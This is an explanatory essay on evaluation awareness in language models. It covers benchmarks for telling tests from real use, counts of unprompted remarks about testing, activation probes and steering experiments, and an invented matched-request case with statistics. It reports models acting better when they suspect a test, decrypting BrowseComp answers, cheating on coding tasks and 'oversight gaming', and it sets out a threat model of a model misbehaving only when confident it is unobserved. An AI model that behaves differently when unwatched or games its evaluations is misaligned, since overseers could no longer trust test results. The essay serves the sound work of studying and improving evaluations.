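The first well-known sign of evaluation awareness came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus was asked to find a sentence planted in a long text and remarked that someone might have put it there "to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, recounts this anecdote and the more systematic work that followed. The Situational Awareness Dataset, also from 2024, tests seven components of situational awareness. In one of its tasks, a model must judge whether a short text comes from a test or from real use.

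Short excerpts leave out most of what a model sees when it is working. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) instead used 1,000 whole transcripts from 61 sources, and nine models judged whether each came from a test. They were scored by the area under the curve, the statistic used earlier for confidence ratings, which here is the probability that a model gives a randomly picked test transcript a higher rating than a randomly picked real one. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. Those models are now well over a year old, so current models may score higher.

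A score of 0.83 may sound too low to worry about, but it depends on which mistakes matter. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, call the ability to recognise real use deployment awareness. If the model's ratings for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, one can work out how often it could safely misbehave while mistaking only one test in 100 for real use:

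| Area under the curve | Tests mistaken for real use | Real conversations recognised as real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 50% |

At 0.95, the model could act on half of all real conversations. A large enough audit would still expose it, because 1 per cent of the 4,100 sessions that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1 is 41 sessions. Brazilek and Ornament suggest making real use look more like testing, so that a model could rarely be confident that it was unobserved. This might reduce the risk from such a model, but it would not help auditors identify one.

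The transcripts may also differ in ways unrelated to testing. *EvalDetectBench* identifies one such difference, the model that wrote each transcript, and includes a correction for it. If one model wrote most of the test transcripts and another wrote most of the real ones, a judge could sort them by writing style and score well without recognising a test.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can tell tests from real use when someone asks. As with the card players, the question may prompt the thought. Asking a copy of the model leaves the original conversation undisturbed, but the copy's answer doesn't show that the original was considering whether it was being tested. Similarly, a person may talk to a caller in good faith for ten minutes and then, when asked whether the call might be a prank, say that it probably is.

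The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore measures prompted and unprompted awareness separately. The researchers ask models in various ways to distinguish tests from real use, and they also count how often models bring up testing themselves. To separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as an oddly empty file system, they collected real tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If a model becomes suspicious when it gets one of these ordinary tasks in the test environment, the environment is the cause, and researchers can improve it. Suspicion caused by the task is harder to remove. The institute tests for risks that arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a well-informed model has good reason to doubt that the work is real.

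### Counting what models mention unasked

Some models write that they suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to its testers, "I think you're testing me", and added that it would prefer them to be honest about it. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that such remarks appeared in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic took this as a sign that it urgently needed to make its scenarios more realistic.

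A count of how often a model mentions being tested needs a baseline, because models may also mention it in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides one by using a second model to search Beam's responses for such remarks, both in safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar in the two settings, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This suggests that most of the evaluations did not seem obviously artificial to Beam, or at least not in a way that showed in its responses.

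A lack of such remarks is some evidence that the model is unaware, so the report goes slightly too far in adding that it is not. The strength of this evidence depends on how readily the model mentions its suspicions, which usually nobody knows. Suppose a model mentions a test 20 per cent of the time when it suspects one, and never otherwise. If a researcher starts with a 50 per cent estimate that the model suspects a test, one silent transcript lowers that to 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 44 per cent. If the model would mention its suspicion 80 per cent of the time, silence lowers the estimate to 17 per cent.

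This sensitivity also changes from model to model. Transformer reports that Astra mentioned testing in its reasoning much more often than Sol, although Astra generally writes down less of its reasoning. The true increase may therefore be larger than the measured one. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a future drop in mentions could mean either that the tests had become more realistic or that the model was disclosing less.

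A model can also mention testing more often without being more suspicious. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them. A model that habitually added "even if this is only a test" to its refusals would have a higher count, whether or not it took the possibility more seriously.

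Figures from different laboratories are even harder to compare. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 per cent for evaluation awareness. This score cannot be compared directly with Sonnet 4.5's 13 per cent, because the scenarios and scoring rules were different, and either can change such a figure a great deal.

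Models also write about graders during training. Anthropic had another model search for this in Mythos 5.1's training episodes, excluding those whose prompts mentioned a grader. Early in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and receives scores, most of the long coding episodes contained reasoning about graders, and the rate stayed fairly constant afterwards. In environments meant to teach good conduct, the rate was around 5 per cent at the end of training.

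A model naturally refers to graders when one is scoring it, but it may carry the habit into other situations, where thoughts about a grader would show only that the model had learned to expect one everywhere. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to show. Only oversight gaming makes a test result misleading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, point out that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

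### Reading suspicion from the activations

Models don't always write down a suspicion that they are being tested, so researchers have also looked for it in the models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models with published parameters to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. For every model, the probe on the best layer had an area under the ROC curve above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

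That result shows that the activations differ between the two kinds of prompt. The difference might come from a representation of being tested, but test questions also tend to be tidier, harder and more often about dangerous subjects. A probe that had learned any of these differences would do fairly well. The same problem arose with skin conductance in the card game, which turned out to follow the size of the possible wins and losses rather than whether a deck was bad. A useful baseline would be a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. If it separates the prompts as well as the probe does, the probe gives no reason to think that the model has drawn any conclusion about its situation.

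Another way to check is to rewrite the prompts to remove the superficial differences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models and eight experiments, reports that the internal signals survive such rewriting. That makes tidiness or length a less likely explanation for them. The paper mainly argues that being able to detect a test, having an internal signal of one and behaving differently because of it are separate matters, and that a claim about a model's evaluation awareness should specify which it concerns. This seems right, and it explains why different measures of evaluation awareness often give such different figures.

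In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used autoencoders of the kind described earlier, in which a language model describes activations in words. They applied the autoencoders to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model appeared to believe that it was being tested but didn't say so. They corroborated their case studies with other methods.

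The system card for Mythos 5.1 gives an example. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model, which kept encouraging the user to turn to friends and a therapist. Nobody mentioned grading, but the descriptions of the model's activations included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Much later, the model mentioned in passing in its written reasoning that the conversation might be a role-play or a test of consistency, which gives the earlier descriptions some independent support.

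Two reasons for caution remain. First, the descriptions can contain false claims, and the model writing them may have noticed for itself that the conversation looked synthetic. Second, the investigators mostly examined transcripts from an early version of the model that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the examples don't show how common unspoken suspicion is. Applying the same method to real conversations would help with both problems. If it also described many of those as evaluations, it would be detecting a habit of the model or the describer rather than a belief about the particular conversation.

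Anthropic has since published a rate. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes it from the November system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. These were the shares of transcripts that reached it:

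| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that the card is unclear about how common evaluation awareness is, and gives almost no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. The second complaint is the more serious. Suppose that the 43 per cent are spread evenly over the scenarios and that the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. All its misbehaviour then comes from the other 57 per cent of transcripts, so its rate without suspicion is 1/0.57, or about 1.75 times the rate in the audit as a whole. Most safety conclusions would survive an error of that size. But if the suspicion is concentrated in the scenarios with the most dangerous temptations, the audit may contain hardly any informative sessions of the kind that matters most. Publishing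 the rates by type of scenario would show which is closer to the truth.

Even the judge's verdict that awareness shaped a choice is an interpretation of a transcript and its readouts, because nobody removed the awareness to see whether the choice would change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Behaviour that depends on recognising the test

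Occasionally a model does something that it could not have done without recognising the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes such cases on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Neither luck nor a general habit of caution could produce that, so the first premise from the card game, that the choice requires the knowledge, is about as secure here as it can be.

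Good conduct in a test rarely shows that a model knows it is being tested, since the model may always be honest. Researchers therefore try changing what the model believes about its situation, most simply by telling it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a programming task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With that line, cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1.

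The fall in Fable 5.2's cheating shows that it can adjust its behaviour to a test. It also suggests that in most of the runs without the line, the model had not already concluded that someone was measuring its conduct. If it had, it would have learned nothing new from the line. Fable 5.1's result is less informative, because that model may have known already, or knowing may have made no difference to its behaviour. peralice calls the work very tentative. The effect of a typical hint may also be smaller, because peralice chose this line as the one that seemed most telling of several tried before.

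Hsu and Arnesen, at OpenAI, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They studied long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure made a large difference, raising its success rate if the stated objective was right and lowering it if the objective was wrong.

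The two experiments are more compatible than they first seem. peralice's line said that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, so it revealed part of the objective as well as the fact of the test. A student who knows that an exam is coming can do little to prepare without knowing the subject. If this is right, asking whether a model knows it is being tested may often be less useful than asking what it thinks the test is for.

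Hsu and Arnesen also compared evaluations with similar decisions in real use. If models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, they should do better in the evaluations, but all six did worse. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning, which suggests that they were trying to satisfy an examiner but misjudged what the examiner wanted. Difficulty could also account for part of the gap, because evaluations often contain unusually hard cases and equally hard real decisions are difficult to find.

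Telling a model that it is being tested only adds that belief. To find out how the model would behave without it, researchers can weaken the model's internal representation of being tested. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes an experiment with several steering vectors. Inhibiting one of them, called "Testing vs. Conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced the model's remarks about being tested. The other vectors and a set of random ones had much smaller effects. With the vector inhibited, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did normally, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

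This is some of the best evidence that an internal sense of being tested improves a model's conduct. The random vectors make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes another result that supports this conclusion. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and removing such reasoning could increase those actions.

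Still, only one of the vectors had much effect, and it may represent more than the belief that the model is being tested. Tests are usually more formal than conversations, and a model that treats a situation as informal might become less careful for that reason alone. Inhibiting the same vector during replays of ordinary real conversations, where the model had no suspicion of a test, would help to separate these explanations. The model's conduct should change little if inhibition works by removing suspicion, but should get worse if inhibition makes the model careless in general.

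Researchers may not have to eliminate evaluation awareness to make tests useful. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for behaving the same way whether or not one believes one is being tested, and Anthropic's written principles for Claude encourage it. If a model recognised every test but never changed its behaviour, people could trust the results. Researchers would need to show that large changes in the model's belief about being tested had little effect on its behaviour, and the Opus 4.6 experiment suggests that this was not yet true of that model.

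### An invented case with matched requests

Suppose that a laboratory sends a model 500 harmful requests from an old safety benchmark and 500 realistic ones modelled on what users write. Afterwards it repeats the experiment with new requests in matched pairs, which ask for the same thing in nearly the same words. One version of each pair has a few signs of a test, such as a placeholder company name. All the figures here are invented:

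| | Test-like requests refused | Realistic requests refused | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched requests | 98% of 500 | 90% of 500 | 8 points | about 3 points |
| Matched requests | 97% of 500 | 95% of 500 | 2 points | about 2.4 points |

The margin comes from the usual formula for two independent proportions, p₁ and p₂, with n requests in each group:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

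The 8-point gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the tests. Requests in old benchmarks tend to be blunt. A user who wants the same information may bury the request in a long story about a novel or a chemistry course, and the model may fail to detect the harm. A crude filter that refused anything containing the word "bomb" could produce the same gap, even though it cannot detect whether it is being tested.

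Matching removes most of the gap, so content and wording probably explain most of it. The remaining 2 points could be chance, since the interval, about −0.4 to 4.4 points, includes zero. But this doesn't show that the model is unaware, either. If the true gap were 2 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 37 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the laboratory would need about 1,500 requests of each kind.

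It could also learn more from the requests it already has by comparing the two versions of each pair. The model complied with 15 test-like requests and 25 realistic ones. Suppose that in 13 pairs it complied with both versions. Then it treated the two versions differently in only 14 pairs, and in 12 of those it refused the test-like one. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time. If the model never complied with both versions of a pair, the split would be 25 to 15, which would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The percentages in the table are the same in both cases.

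A significant gap would still leave its cause open, and matching has a drawback of its own. When the laboratory made the wording alike, it may have removed the very signs by which the model recognised tests, or made both versions look equally suspicious. Either would shrink the gap without making the model any less aware. These further measurements would do more to settle the matter:

| Measurement | Result that would support an effect of awareness | Result that would point elsewhere |
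|---|---|---|
| Ask fresh copies how likely each request is to be a test | They give the test-like versions higher ratings | They rate both versions alike, so the comparison can't test for awareness |
| Change one sign of a test at a time | Refusals change with signs that have no bearing on harm | Refusals change only when the request seems more harmful |
| Read the activations before the model answers | The model refuses more often when the readout indicates a test, even among equally harmful requests | The readout predicts nothing once harmfulness is taken into account |
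| Inhibit the representation of being tested | Refusals of test-like requests fall to the rate for realistic ones, which stays the same | Refusals of both kinds fall equally, or neither changes |

The last measurement is the most direct because it changes the supposed cause while keeping the request the same. Detecting an effect of only 2 points would require many requests. Running each one ten times would be easy and would reduce the randomness in the model's answers, but it would not replace a wider range of requests, since the model may respond unusually to a few of them.

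If inhibiting the representation lowered refusals of both kinds, the intervention might have weakened refusals in general, or the model might have suspected that the realistic requests were also tests, which they were. To find out which, the laboratory would have to include conversations that really came from users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes how to do this before release by having the new model continue anonymised conversations from a recent model. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* adds that the company has extended the method to agents that use tools. A replay may still contain clues, because the earlier replies are in another model's style, but it avoids the strange scenarios that most often make models suspicious.

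Replays can cover only situations that have already come up. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that every measure of evaluation awareness has this limit, including probes and mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning, because researchers need data from real use to check whether the measure works. They have plenty of such data on refusals of everyday harmful requests, but none on a model's first real chance to do serious damage. Tests of that situation are also the ones that a well-informed model has most reason to suspect.
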